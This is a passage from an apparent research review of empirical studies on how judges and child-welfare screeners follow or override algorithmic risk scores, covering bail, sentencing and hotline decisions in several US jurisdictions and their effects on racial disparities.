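Stevenson found that even the early change only slightly increased the share of defendants released before trial. One likely reason is that many people who used to get money bail could pay it. If a judge waives a $200 bail that the defendant would have posted that afternoon, the decision is more lenient, but the defendant would have gone home anyway. Missed court dates and crime before trial rose with the extra releases.

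Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) found a similar decline in Virginia, where judges used risk scores less over time when sentencing. Albright's data end in June 2013, shortly before Kentucky replaced its score with the Public Safety Assessment, so they can't show how long the effect of the recommendation lasted. Fading effects matter when evaluating a tool in its first few months, because an early study of the Kentucky law would have greatly overstated its lasting effect on bail decisions.

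### Equal scores and unequal leniency

A score can make decisions more uniform only if judges respond to it in the same way. In the 2024 version of her paper, Albright found that Kentucky's recommendation helped Black defendants less than white defendants with identical scores. The main reason was that judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation for any defendant.

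An invented example shows how this can create a racial gap. Before the law, two judges in different counties each release 30% of their 1,000 low-risk defendants without money bail. After the law, the first judge, whose defendants are 90% white and 10% Black, releases 50%. The second, whose defendants are half white and half Black, releases 35%. Each judge still releases Black and white defendants at the same rate, but across the two counties the rate rises to about 45% for white defendants and 37.5% for Black defendants.

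Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed places may have felt that the recommendation gave them less political cover. This is speculative, and the April 2025 version of the paper leaves out the racial analysis. Stevenson found that the law had no effect on racial disparities in who stayed in jail, once she allowed for different trends across the state's regions. Her finding is compatible with Albright's, because Albright measured whether judges required money bail and Stevenson measured who was in jail. Albright notes that Stevenson and Doleac also found signs that Virginia judges were more lenient with white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same score.

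Adjusting the model would not fix uneven use of its recommendations, which is a different problem from biased scores. A state would have to find out which courts are ignoring the recommendations and why.

### When judges override

Judges clearly respond to scores and recommendations, but this does not show whether they are right when they depart from them. The most detailed evidence comes from Angelova and colleagues, whose study appeared in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025. Their 2023 working paper covers 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020.

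The city's tool scored defendants from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for anyone who scored 6 for a new arrest, about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 54% of these recommendations and 12% of recommendations to release. The tool still influenced them, since the release rate fell by almost 14 percentage points where its advice switched from release to detention.

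The researchers compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. They can do this because the court runs day and night and its judges rotate, so people arrested at the same place and time are assigned to judges almost at random.

Random assignment of cases to judges lets researchers learn much more from the records. When Angelova and colleagues ignored it and allowed for every possible outcome among the detained defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. When they used it, they estimated the share at 90%, with a standard error of 6 percentage points. Their estimate that relies least on extrapolation is at least 87%. On average, the misconduct rate among defendants whom judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had released the same number of people, a difference of about 300 offences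 a year.

The researchers also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than chance. They put the misconduct rate among all defendants at 14.7%, which is the rate a judge would see, on average, by releasing people at random. The actual rate among released defendants was 15.9%. Since judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of the people they detained would have committed misconduct.

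Taken literally, these estimates imply that releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants but raised total misconduct from 13.2 to about 14.7 cases per 100 defendants. The comparison with chance is much less certain than the comparison with the algorithm. The 69% has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be from about 42% to 97%, and the 14.7% is also an estimate, with a standard error of 1 point.

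The 90% is a share of judges, so it does not mean that nine out of ten overrides were mistakes. Each judge's result is an average over all her decisions, and a judge in this group may have made many good overrides that her bad ones outweighed.

### What set the better judges apart

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. This does not look like luck, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for noise.

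The researchers could not say with confidence which judges made up the 10%, because individual results were too noisy. Their "high-skill" group contains every judge with more than a 10% estimated chance of beating the algorithm, so it probably includes some who did not beat it. As a group, these judges still had a misconduct rate 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, while the other judges' rate was 3.5 points above it.

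The better judges overrode about as often as the rest, and did not differ significantly in experience, gender, race, political party or legal training. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but this may be due to chance. The researchers tested eight characteristics, and in eight independent tests there is about a one in three chance that at least one will look significant by accident.

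The better and weaker judges used the facts available to the algorithm in much the same way. Angelova and colleagues trained a separate model to imitate each group's decisions from those facts alone. The two models performed about equally well, and slightly worse than the algorithm. The better judges did better than the model that imitated them, and the weaker judges did worse than theirs. The difference between the groups therefore seems to come from how judges used information the algorithm lacked.

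Judges in this city generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, so the researchers could see most of the information the judges used. The weaker judges were harsher towards defendants with no phone number or an out-of-state address, although neither predicted misconduct very well. They were also more lenient than their colleagues towards defendants who were accused of violence against an adult or had other warning signs in the report, even though these factors predicted misconduct.

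The weaker judges also reacted more to shocking cases. After a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, release rates fell by 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts. Such a case gives almost no information about the next defendant, and a different judge had usually released the person arrested. The fall was 5.6 points among the weaker judges, while the better judges showed no detectable change. Release rates fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by under one point for white defendants.

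Angelova and colleagues see this as an overreaction to a vivid event. Albright suggests that judges may also expect more scrutiny after such a crime, which would make leniency riskier for them. Release rates returned to normal by the fourth shift, so any fear of blame did not last long.

Better prediction may not fully explain the better judges' results. The weaker judges were about 10 percentage points more likely to require money bail from defendants with the same score. The better judges more often ordered supervision, drug or alcohol treatment, or no contact with the victim. If supervision or treatment prevents some misconduct, these judges may have done better partly by lowering their defendants' risk. The study can't separate this effect from skill in choosing whom to release. The difference matters for policy because a court could offer supervision to more defendants without teaching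 judges to predict better.

In a survey of 28 of the judges, the more accurate ones said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, and less to race. More accurate judges also tended to have smaller racial gaps in release among defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. The researchers suggest teaching judges which extra facts are worth considering and giving them feedback on the defendants they release. These ideas are reasonable, but the survey was small and the study did not test them.

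### Lawful reasons to depart from a prediction

These comparisons count a decision as worse if it leads to more misconduct. A judge might object that she had another good reason for her decision. For example, she may release a father because jailing him would leave his children alone, even though he is likely to miss a court date. If she does this often, the defendants she releases will commit more misconduct than those an algorithm would release at the same rate, even if she predicts misconduct perfectly.

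This objection has limited force in the city Angelova and colleagues studied, because the law there allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. The researchers still checked whether different priorities could explain their results, for example if some judges cared about violence but not about missed court dates. The results were similar when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent ones. When they weighted each offence by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. They also repeated the analysis for defendants of different races, ages, education levels and charges, and in every group at least 74% of judges did worse.

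These checks make it unlikely that most judges were deliberately giving up accuracy for some other aim. But none of them accounts for defendants' family circumstances, for example, so they might not reveal a judge who made exceptions for parents.

The objection is much stronger at sentencing, because judges may also consider blame and punishment. Stevenson and Doleac found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that Virginia judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but they found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending.

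Age is part of the explanation. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so youth raises the score, but judges have long treated it as a reason for leniency because they regard young people as less responsible for their actions. The Virginia judges systematically gave young defendants lighter sentences than their scores suggested. Stevenson and Doleac think earlier studies may have overestimated judges' prediction errors by treating such leniency as a mistake.

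A judge can read a score correctly, accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend, and still think he deserves a second chance. Age is one of the strongest predictors in the score, so if judges won't hold youth against a defendant, the tool can do much less to reduce crime than its accuracy suggests. A state that wants judges to follow such a score more closely first has to decide whether it wants them to punish people more severely for being young.

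## Records of deployed tools in child protection and other social services

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool is the most studied child protection tool in daily use. Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used it since August 2016, and the county has given several research teams access to its records. None of these teams could randomly assign who saw a score, so their studies compare decisions before and after the tool was introduced, simulate the decisions the tool's scores alone would have produced, or use a fault in the software.

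### Who can override the Allegheny tool

Pennsylvania law requires an investigation of every report that alleges abuse as the state defines it, so the score can affect only the remaining reports, which mostly concern neglect. These reports made up about 85% of those studied in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026). *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure in the tool's early years. A call screener gathered the facts, made a recommendation and then ran the tool. A supervisor read the report and the score and made the final decision.

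The screen shows the score of the highest-scoring child in the report. In the first version, each child had separate scores for foster placement and for a new call to the hotline, and the screen showed the highest score of either type among all the children in the report. A placement score of 18 or more also produced a "mandatory screen-in" label, but staff could still close the report if a supervisor approved. Between August 2016 and May 2018, 29.3% of the children in reports that staff were free to close had a placement score of 18 or more.

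The county added a default for low scores in November 2018. It covered about 4% of reports at first, and the county widened it in October 2019. A screener who wants an investigation despite a low-risk label doesn't need a supervisor's approval, so overriding the tool takes more effort when closing a report than when investigating one. The county presumably worries more about missing a child in danger than about investigating a family unnecessarily.

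### When the screen showed the wrong score

For part of the tool's first year and a half, the software sometimes showed the wrong score. Its database queries returned zeros for some facts about a family, such as earlier contact with child protection, when the true values were higher. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores from the correct records, so they could compare the score the worker saw for each report with the correct one. Most of the errors were small.

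Workers did not simply follow the displayed score. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in nearly 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the rest. They also screened in a roughly constant share of the reports that should have had the mandatory label, regardless of the displayed score, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

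These decisions seem to have been sensible. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, more than half of those with an underestimated score led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others. Investigators could not see the score, so it could not have directly influenced their decisions about services.

The workers could do this because they still had the case records, which contained the correct information. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed, so they were used to reading a family's history themselves. De-Arteaga and colleagues do not know whether staff hired later would have done as well. If staff who have always worked with a score never learn to read the records properly, a similar fault could do much more damage ten years after a tool is introduced than in its first year.

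The tool did not show which facts had produced the score. If it had, a worker might have noticed that the software had recorded no earlier reports about a family she knew well. But she might also have trusted the summary and stopped opening the records. We can't tell from the Allegheny data which effect would have been stronger.

### How far workers compensated

The same three researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, later reanalysed the glitch in a longer paper with nearly the same title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They point out that the glitch did not affect families at random, because a false zero lowers a family's score only if the family has something in its records. Families with underestimated scores could therefore differ from other families in ways that also affected the workers' decisions.

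The regression suggests this happened. It compares reports with the same *correct* score and controls for the type of allegation, the time of year and the worker. The odds of screening in were about 1.7 times as high for underestimated reports as for correctly scored ones ($e^{0.53}$); they would have been equal if workers had exactly made up for the errors. Once investigated, the underestimated reports also had about 2.8 times the odds of leading to services or a reopened case ($e^{1.015}$).

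So these families were probably at higher risk than even their correct scores indicated, and the workers seem to have noticed. This is good evidence that the workers did not follow the score blindly. But we cannot judge from it how well they would correct a random error in an ordinary case, which is what an agency would most want to know.

There is much less evidence about scores that were too high. In the original analysis, workers screened in 66% of all reports with the mandatory label and 57% of those that had it by mistake, so they seem to have partly corrected for the mistakes. But Fogliato and colleagues count only 41 reports with a mistaken label, so the 57% could easily be off by 15 percentage points in either direction. In their regression, by contrast, mistaken labels made workers somewhat more likely to screen in reports, and those reports then led to services less often. Neither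 result is statistically significant by their strict standard, but together they suggest that requiring a supervisor's approval may have led to some needless investigations.

After the tool was introduced, workers screened in 77% of reports whose correct placement score was high enough for the label, up from 65%. The rate was about the same whether the label appeared or the glitch had hidden it. If the label had caused the whole increase, the rate would probably have been lower where workers never saw it. One possible explanation is that most of these reports still had fairly high displayed scores. The tool may also have made workers pay more attention to family history in general. Or the families with hidden labels may have been at higher risk to begin with, in which case the comparison would be weak evidence about the label's effect.

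Judges have also responded unevenly to errors in recommendations. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Shawn Bushway and others of how Maryland judges responded to recommended sentences that people had miscalculated. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were too lenient, but they discounted those that were too harsh.

### Two explanations for a narrower racial gap

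About half of the reports in Allegheny County involve a Black child, although about 13% of residents are Black. Staff also screen in reports about Black children more often than those about white children. Cheng and colleagues conclude that workers narrowed this gap, while Rittenhouse and colleagues, who made a different comparison, conclude that the tool did.

| Gap in screening rates, in percentage points | Workers before the tool | Workers with the tool | Tool alone (simulated) |
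|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Somewhat above 9 | 9 | 20 |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | 10.9 | 7.6 | – |
| Fogliato and colleagues | 9 | 9 | 15 |

Cheng and colleagues compare workers who had the tool with an imaginary hotline where the tool makes every decision. Rittenhouse and colleagues compare the actual hotline before and after it adopted the tool. Both claims can be true if workers with the tool produce a smaller gap than either workers or the tool would alone.

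An invented example shows how a combination can have a smaller gap than either of its parts. A county receives 100 reports about Black families and 100 about white families. Fifty of the Black families and 30 of the white families have a high score.

- The tool alone investigates everyone with a high score, which means 50 Black and 30 white families. The gap is 20 points.
- Workers alone investigate 30% of low-scoring families of either race, 70% of high-scoring Black families and 50% of high-scoring white families. This gives 50 Black and 36 white families, a gap of 14 points.
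- When workers have the tool, its default leads them to investigate 70% of high-scoring white families too. They now investigate 50 Black and 42 white families, a gap of 8 points.

The tool narrows the racial gap because staff now treat high-scoring families of both races alike. Workers also narrow it by not always following the score. They close some high-scoring reports and investigate some low-scoring ones, so a difference in scores matters less than it would if decisions were based on the score alone.

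The Allegheny results fit this account fairly well. Rittenhouse and colleagues find the largest change among reports scored 18 to 20, where the gap fell by 6 points from about 9. They attribute most of this drop to the high-risk default. Fogliato and colleagues find no sign that workers responded to scores differently by race. The gap was smaller than with the tool alone, which they attribute to the other information workers considered.

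Cheng and colleagues' comparison with the tool alone doesn't show that the workers' overrides were good ones. Anyone who follows the score loosely will usually have a smaller gap than someone who follows it strictly, even if their departures from it make no sense. Workers who chose reports by tossing a coin would have no gap at all. Cheng and colleagues' interviews about why workers disagreed with the tool are more useful for judging the overrides. The county also never intended the tool to decide alone, so the 20-point gap would result from a policy that nobody has proposed there.

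### Whether the tool really narrowed the gap

Rittenhouse and colleagues use 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019 over which staff had discretion. Their estimate is the change in the difference between the two groups:

$$(B_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{after}}) - (B_{\text{before}} - W_{\text{before}})$$

where $B$ and $W$ are the screening rates for reports with at least one Black child and for reports with white but no Black children. The gap fell by 3.3 points, or about 31%. When they compare reports with similar scores, allegations and children, the gap is 6.4 points before the tool and falls by 3.1.

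Fogliato and colleagues made a similar comparison for 2015 to 2017 and found no change in the gap. The rate fell from 68% to 62% for reports with a Black child and from 59% to 53% for other reports, leaving the gap at 9 points. Chance could explain much of the disagreement, since by a rough calculation their estimate has a margin of error of about plus or minus 2.5 points. The starting point also matters. In Rittenhouse and colleagues' data, the gap was unusually small in the last full quarter before the tool came into use, and that quarter affects the result more when a comparison has only a year and a half of earlier records.

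The yearly figures in the longer study also show that the overall gap fell sharply when the tool was introduced, then widened again. The reduction lasted only among high-scoring reports. Judges in Kentucky similarly went back to their old bail habits over time, but in Allegheny a default backed by a supervisor's approval may have preserved part of the effect.

Rittenhouse and colleagues know of no other change in how the county screened reports when the tool arrived, but a 2014 state law had widened the definition of abuse and the list of people who must report it. Staff screen in all abuse reports regardless of the tool, so the researchers can use these reports to check the tool's effect on foster care, but not its effect on screening. To do this, they subtract any change in the racial gap among abuse reports from the change in the gap among reports the tool could affect.

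Before the tool, reports with a Black child were 3.5 percentage points more likely to lead to a removal within three months. The tool appears to have reduced this difference by 1.7 points, or 48%. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 3.5 points to a tiny increase, so the evidence for an effect on removals is weaker than for an effect on screening.

Investigators don't see the score, so the tool can change removals only by changing which families they visit. Rittenhouse and colleagues think it led to investigations of more white children at high risk of removal. If so, the racial gap may have narrowed partly because the county removed more white children, which most people wouldn't assume on hearing that a tool reduced racial disparities in foster care.

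Among 29 screeners who handled at least 20 reports both before and after the tool arrived, racial gaps varied much less between screeners in the later period. This would be a benefit, since a family's treatment should not depend on who answers the phone. But a screener with 20 reports, half of them about Black children, could easily have a gap of 20 percentage points by chance. If screeners handled more reports after the tool arrived, chance would produce smaller gaps, which would explain some of the drop in variation.

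Two of the paper's three authors, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, built the tool under contract and still work with the county. Their involvement is a reason to want other researchers to replicate the result, especially since Fogliato and colleagues did not find it when they studied a shorter period.

### Did the screening decisions get better?

A smaller racial gap is not necessarily an improvement, because an agency could achieve one by ignoring Black children in danger or investigating white families for no reason. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore also compared families with the same potential for later harm, which they measured by whether a child left at home entered foster care within six months. On this measure, the gap fell from about 9–10 points to about 6–7. These are ranges because the researchers had to allow for outcomes they couldn't observe.

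They then counted two kinds of apparent mistake, missed cases and needless investigations. In a missed case, a report was closed and a child entered foster care within six months. They defined needless investigations in two ways, one based on foster care and the other on whether the investigator substantiated any allegation.

| Per 1,000 reports | White: before | White: after | Black: before | Black: after |
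|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, child removed within six months | 15.0 | 11.7 | 30.2 | 27.0 |
| Investigated, no removal within six months | 370 | 356 | 428 | 412 |
| Investigated, nothing substantiated | 217 | 178 | 248 | 202 |

All of these fell. Both measures of needless investigation rose among abuse reports, which the tool could not affect, so a general decline in needless investigations is unlikely to explain the fall. The researchers could not run the same check for missed cases, because staff never close an abuse report.

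Missed cases fell mainly among reports with high scores, where investigations that did not lead to a removal also became more common. Both changes are what one would expect from a default that makes staff investigate more high-scoring families. Whether the trade is good depends on how much the investigations helped, since a family might receive useful services without losing a child or go through a frightening investigation for nothing.

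These measures also rely on removal, an imperfect proxy for harm, so the hospital records in the Colorado trial are better evidence on safety.

The county also commissioned an outside evaluation from Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University, which it published in 2019. They looked for a break in trends when the tool was introduced and followed the results for 17 months. As Cheng and colleagues summarize, accuracy improved for children whom staff screened in but may have fallen slightly for those they screened out. The overall screening rate did not fall. The racial gap narrowed in screening rates but may have widened in accuracy. Rittenhouse and colleagues add that accuracy improved mainly for white children, and that the evaluation had limited power to detect effects.

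The evaluation is less favourable than the later paper, which reports fewer mistakes for children of both races. The later paper has a longer follow-up but also defines mistakes differently, so the two do not directly contradict each other. In both, white children seem to have gained at least as much as Black children. Missed cases fell by 22% for white children and 11% for Black children.

Cheng and colleagues found that the tool predicted the outcomes it was trained on better than workers did, but that the workers, like those in Colorado, were aiming at something else. So none of this shows that the county would do better to follow the score more closely.

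### Scores in the morning but not the afternoon

A technical fault also let researchers compare decisions made with and without the score in the large western county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied. The county introduced its score in December 2021, but its case management system could display it only in morning screening sessions. Afternoon teams, drawn from the same staff, decided without it.

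The researchers had about 130,000 observations, each pairing a child with a report, from October 2020 to September 2023. They conclude that the score made teams less likely to screen in low-risk children and, when they did screen them in, more likely to give the family an informal assessment instead of a formal investigation. They found no such effects for higher-risk children. If this is right, the score mainly spared families a response that was unnecessary or harsher than needed.

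The evidence for this is weaker than the size of the dataset suggests. The main regressions use only 6,845 observations. The researchers planned to subtract any difference between morning and afternoon decisions that existed before the tool. But the timestamps from that period were too unreliable to tell morning sessions from afternoon ones, so the researchers relied on statistical controls for the supervisor, the date and the type of case.

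After the tool arrived, morning teams screened in 48% of children and afternoon teams 37%, although the average score was the same. This difference could mean that the tool increased investigations, but morning teams may well have always screened in more. The reports also differed between sessions. Afternoon teams heard more from medical staff, for example, and more about children with very low scores.

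With all the controls, the main estimates imply that using the score lowered the chance of screening in by about 9 percentage points for children in the low and medium risk categories, and by 2 to 4 points for the others. The differences between categories are marginally significant. The evidence for a shift towards informal assessment is weaker. In the simplest regression, formal investigations of low-risk children fall by 16 points and informal assessments rise by 2. With all the controls, formal investigations fall by about 1 point and informal assessments fall by 8.

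A further analysis of 22,792 observations compares cases by whether the score was available, not by whether the team used it. When the score was available, the chance of being screened in was about 4 percentage points lower for low-risk children and about 5 points higher for high-risk children. The increase for high-risk children conflicts with the finding that the tool affected only low-risk cases. Both analyses suggest that the score slightly reduced investigations of low-risk children, but the size of that reduction and the effect at higher scores remain unclear.

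The dashboard may also have acted as a mild recommendation. Haim and Vaithianathan compared reports just below and just above the points where the risk label and its colour change. Teams were more likely to screen in a report, and to choose a formal investigation, when it was just inside the red band than when it was just inside the orange. This fits McLaughlin and Spiess's suspicion that people can read a high score as advice to act. However, most of the other boundaries made no difference, and teams were less likely to screen in reports just above the line between "very low" and "low" than those just below it, which is hard to explain except by chance.

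Haim and Vaithianathan report that the effects were strongest in the first months and then faded, although they do not give separate estimates for each period. Teams kept opening the tool and, if anything, used it more over time. They may have looked at the score and disregarded it, or learned from it and begun to judge reports similarly without its help. In the second case, the tool would have done lasting good that would no longer show up in a comparison of mornings and afternoons. The model may also have become less accurate after the pandemic changed who reported families and why.

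Children were removed from home within 75 days in 0.36% of reports where teams chose to use the score, compared with 0.13% where they did not. The difference is statistically significant, but only about 16 children were removed in one group and 10 in the other. Teams may also have consulted the score more often in worrying cases, so this is not good evidence that the score caused removals.

### Other counties and abandoned tools

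Results from one county may reflect its staff or procedures, so comparing many counties is useful. *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Martin Eiermann, 2024) used aggregate data from 121 American counties. According to Haim and Vaithianathan's summary, Eiermann found no clear reduction in later maltreatment assessments. Racial gaps narrowed, but agencies may have intervened more often with children from poorer families.

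A risk score could plausibly narrow the gap between Black and white families while drawing more attention to poorer ones, because many models learn from public records and poorer families tend to leave more of them. In Allegheny, however, Fogliato and colleagues found that the gap between poorer neighbourhoods and the rest narrowed. Before the tool, staff screened in 66% of reports from poorer neighbourhoods and 61% of the rest. Afterwards, they screened in 58% and 57%. The tool alone would have produced a wider gap, with rates of 65% and 54%.

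Eiermann studied tools that staff use after the agency has opened an investigation, as in Northampton. E. M. Parker and colleagues (2022) studied a tool for the same stage, from the organization Eckerd, and found that within a single state it increased investigations of poorer families in some counties and reduced disparities in others. A national average could hide much of this variation.

Some agencies have stopped using their tools. The child welfare systems of Illinois and Los Angeles County each dropped a privately developed algorithm after a brief trial. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to high error rates and to "black box" models that agencies could not inspect. Los Angeles later began working on a new model with the team that built Allegheny's. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, Oregon stopped using an algorithm after concerns that it might disproportionately affect Black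 families, and California abandoned plans for one partly for similar reasons.

An agency can reject a tool that keeps flagging the wrong families, or that nobody can explain, without a randomized trial. But whether a model will widen racial gaps depends on how staff use it. In Allegheny, the racial gap in decisions workers made with the tool was much smaller than the model's scores alone would have suggested. Another county cannot count on the same result, particularly if its staff have less time to read the records or less freedom to disagree with the tool.

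The published evidence also comes from an unusual group of agencies. Allegheny told researchers about its glitch and let them study the consequences, but Cheng and colleagues note that many agencies are reluctant to share even public information about their tools. Agencies that invite scrutiny probably also take more care over training and maintenance, so a typical tool may well work less smoothly than the ones researchers have studied.

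## Interviews, observation and recorded meetings

When a software fault gave some Allegheny families scores that were too low, hotline staff still investigated many of them. The county's records show this, but not what the staff noticed or how they reasoned. To find that out, researchers have to ask the staff, watch them work or record their discussions.

In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) interviewed and observed nine call screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny's hotline office. They spent about 37 hours with the staff and saw them make 21 recommendations or decisions using the tool.

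The staff often knew things about a family that the model could not take into account. In one case a high score seemed to come mostly from a father's records, but the screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another the score was low, but the caller had raised concerns about a visiting relative. Screeners also discounted long strings of reports if they thought separated parents were reporting each other out of spite. Cheng and colleagues interviewed staff in the same office and quote a worker who thought a prison term ten years ago had no bearing on the present.

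Staff are less reliable when they describe how much the score affects them. One screener told Kawakami and colleagues that it had never changed a recommendation. But while they were watching, the same screener switched from closing a report to investigating it after seeing a high score, although the score was too low to trigger the mandatory label. The researchers would have missed this if they had only done interviews. However, people may behave differently when someone is watching, and 21 decisions are far too few to estimate how often scores change minds. None of these methods can show whether children ended up safer.

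### What teams said in Douglas County

The closest look at real decisions comes from Douglas County, Colorado, which filmed 52 screening team meetings during its randomized trial. Eiermann and colleagues analysed transcripts of the 41 surviving recordings, which cover 207 reports of maltreatment.

Teams spent about 12 minutes on the average report, though one took a minute and another took 40. They read the family's history, then the new report, and discussed what to do. A team with access to the score was supposed to open it only after reaching an initial view. The score, like the one in Grimon and Mills's trial, ran from 1 to 20, predicted placement outside the home within two years and did not take the new report into account.

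When the score agreed with caseworkers, they said something like "sounds about right" and went on to the next case. Eiermann and colleagues never saw anyone question a score that supported the team's decision.

Teams mostly ignored scores in the middle of the range. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another team got an 8 on a difficult case and found it no help. But a score near the middle of the scale can mean a low risk. Children with scores below 9 had less than a 5% chance of placement, compared with 35% for a score of 20. An 8 is therefore neutral only if the agency's threshold for investigating is a risk of about 5%. The screen showed these percentages, but the teams discussed only the scores, and no team used the percentages to set a cut-off. Treating an 8 as a 50% chance of placement is a more serious mistake than ignoring the difference between an 8 and a 12,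 which may have mattered little because the risk rises slowly in that range.

A high score changed the decision in only two cases. In one, the team had decided to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important details, and then saw that the score was 16. A caseworker said the child's cuts were the one thing stopping her from agreeing to close the case. A colleague replied that the cuts could have come from scratching. The caseworker pointed out that the report did not establish this, and she urged the others to take the doubt seriously. The team reversed its decision.

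This was a sensible way to use the score, even though it contained no information about the cuts. As Bayes' rule implies, the same ambiguous injury is more worrying in a child who was already at higher risk.

The other case was an allegation of sexual abuse. The team had closed the report because the agency already had another one open about the same child. After seeing a score of 20, a caseworker said she was uncomfortable with closing it, and the team asked the colleagues handling the open report to look into both allegations together.

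Teams changed their decision on two of the 207 reports, but only some of the teams could see a score. If those teams discussed half the reports, they changed about 2% of their decisions. Both changes were towards investigating, so the score may have made teams slightly more cautious. In another discussion, caseworkers worried that a report's score would lead a supervisor to overturn their decision to close it.

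Eiermann and colleagues also found no association between the score and the team's decision (p = 0.72), which they take as confirmation that scores rarely changed minds. I put little weight on this.

The estimate is so imprecise that the odds of an investigation could be three times as high for a score of 20 as for a score of 1, or about 85% lower. It also does not compare teams that saw scores with teams that did not.

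The transcripts have other limits. The caseworkers knew that researchers would study the recordings, but they chatted freely about their private lives, so Eiermann and colleagues doubt they censored themselves much. The filming also took place soon after the county introduced the tool, and staff may have used it differently once they were familiar with it.

### Reasons for setting a score aside

Teams usually reacted to a surprising score by looking for something wrong with it. They most often complained that it relied too heavily on the past. One team closed a report with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the family's earlier problems. In another case, a caseworker thought the score was too low because it could not reflect a recent divorce, which seemed to have set off a parent's drinking.

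Caseworkers also suspected that the model gave too much weight to particular facts, especially alcohol use. They distinguished between a parent who drinks and a parent who drives a child while drunk, and doubted that the model could. They thought it lacked context, such as whether the caller was trustworthy, which parent the child was staying with, or whether the family was already getting help. They justified four decisions to close a report by saying that the family already had a social worker or that a parent was already seeing a counsellor.

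Some of these reasons are good, since the model left out the current report. The complaint about history is more doubtful, because a team that dismisses a family's past ignores most of the information in the score.

Caseworkers gave these reasons after they had made up their minds, and they did not look for the same flaws in scores they agreed with. They may have sincerely believed these reasons, but the reasons may not explain their decisions. Some reasons were also based on mistakes about the model. For example, caseworkers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but this model did not use criminal records.

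*A Case Study of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Agencies* (Farley, Loper and colleagues, 2023) describes similar complaints in two county agencies. The researchers conducted 26 interviews and seven observations, then discussed their findings with 39 people in focus groups. Staff, especially supervisors, valued the tool as a source of extra information. But they said that its predictions often did not fit the content of the report or the requirements of the law, and that it was hard to use in a group discussion.

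### Guessing how the model works

Allegheny County publishes detailed documentation of its model online but tells its own screeners very little about it, because the designers feared that staff would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. Most of the staff whom Kawakami and colleagues met had used the tool for years without knowing what went into it, and one screener asked the researchers whether they knew.

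Screeners therefore worked out for themselves how the tool scored reports. They bet informally on what a score would be, as caseworkers in Douglas County did, and discussed surprising scores with colleagues. Some ran the tool twice, once with a certain relative in the report and once without, to see how much that person changed the score. Their conclusions were roughly right, with some errors.

| What many workers believed | How the model works |
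|---|---|
| More earlier reports raise the score | Correct |
| Any contact with public services raises it | Partly correct: substance abuse records raise it slightly, but records of neurotic disorders lower it, and the county removed welfare records in 2018 |
| More people in the report raise it | Correct for parents, alleged victims and alleged perpetrators, but more children lower it |
| Younger victims raise it | Largely correct |
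| The current allegation makes little or no difference | Incorrect since 2018, when the county added broad categories of allegation |

These beliefs affected decisions. A screener who thinks a score is high only because the family is large will discount it, and will discount it too much if several family members are children. One supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 on a second run with no apparent change in the inputs. Experiences like this led some staff to consider the tool unreliable.

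Betting on scores also teaches screeners to predict the model's output, but it teaches them nothing about whether the model is right about children. Staff could comment on doubtful scores in the tool, but they said they seldom got a useful answer. Some got replies explaining why the score was correct, and several stopped commenting.

### Managers, colleagues and blame

According to Allegheny County DHS's *Predictive Risk Algorithms* (2024), screeners are always free to treat the score as one part of a broader judgment. Several of the screeners Kawakami and colleagues interviewed felt less free. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff had overridden the high-risk default. Staff knew of no official limit but believed they had exceeded an unspoken one in some months. Some said they occasionally investigated a family against their own judgment so that no one could accuse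 them of not using the tool.

Overriding the score also took more work, because staff had to write an explanation they doubted anyone would read. Some thought they now disagreed with the tool less often, partly because they had got used to it and partly because they no longer expected their objections to change anything. A researcher who saw only the falling number of overrides might conclude that staff had come to trust the score.

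Supervisors also faced pressure to send fewer reports for investigation. Caseworkers complained to them about investigations they considered pointless, without being able to see the scores that had prompted those investigations. One supervisor closed a report that had scored 13, partly to spare the caseworkers. A screener guessed that the county would need at least 50% more caseworkers if the hotline always followed the tool.

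Fear of blame can also lead staff to depart from a recommendation. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial decisions, 48 of them in Virginia. Pretrial officers there interview defendants in jail, calculate a risk score and send the judge a recommendation. They can depart from the tool's recommendation, but under state guidelines they should do so in no more than 15% of cases.

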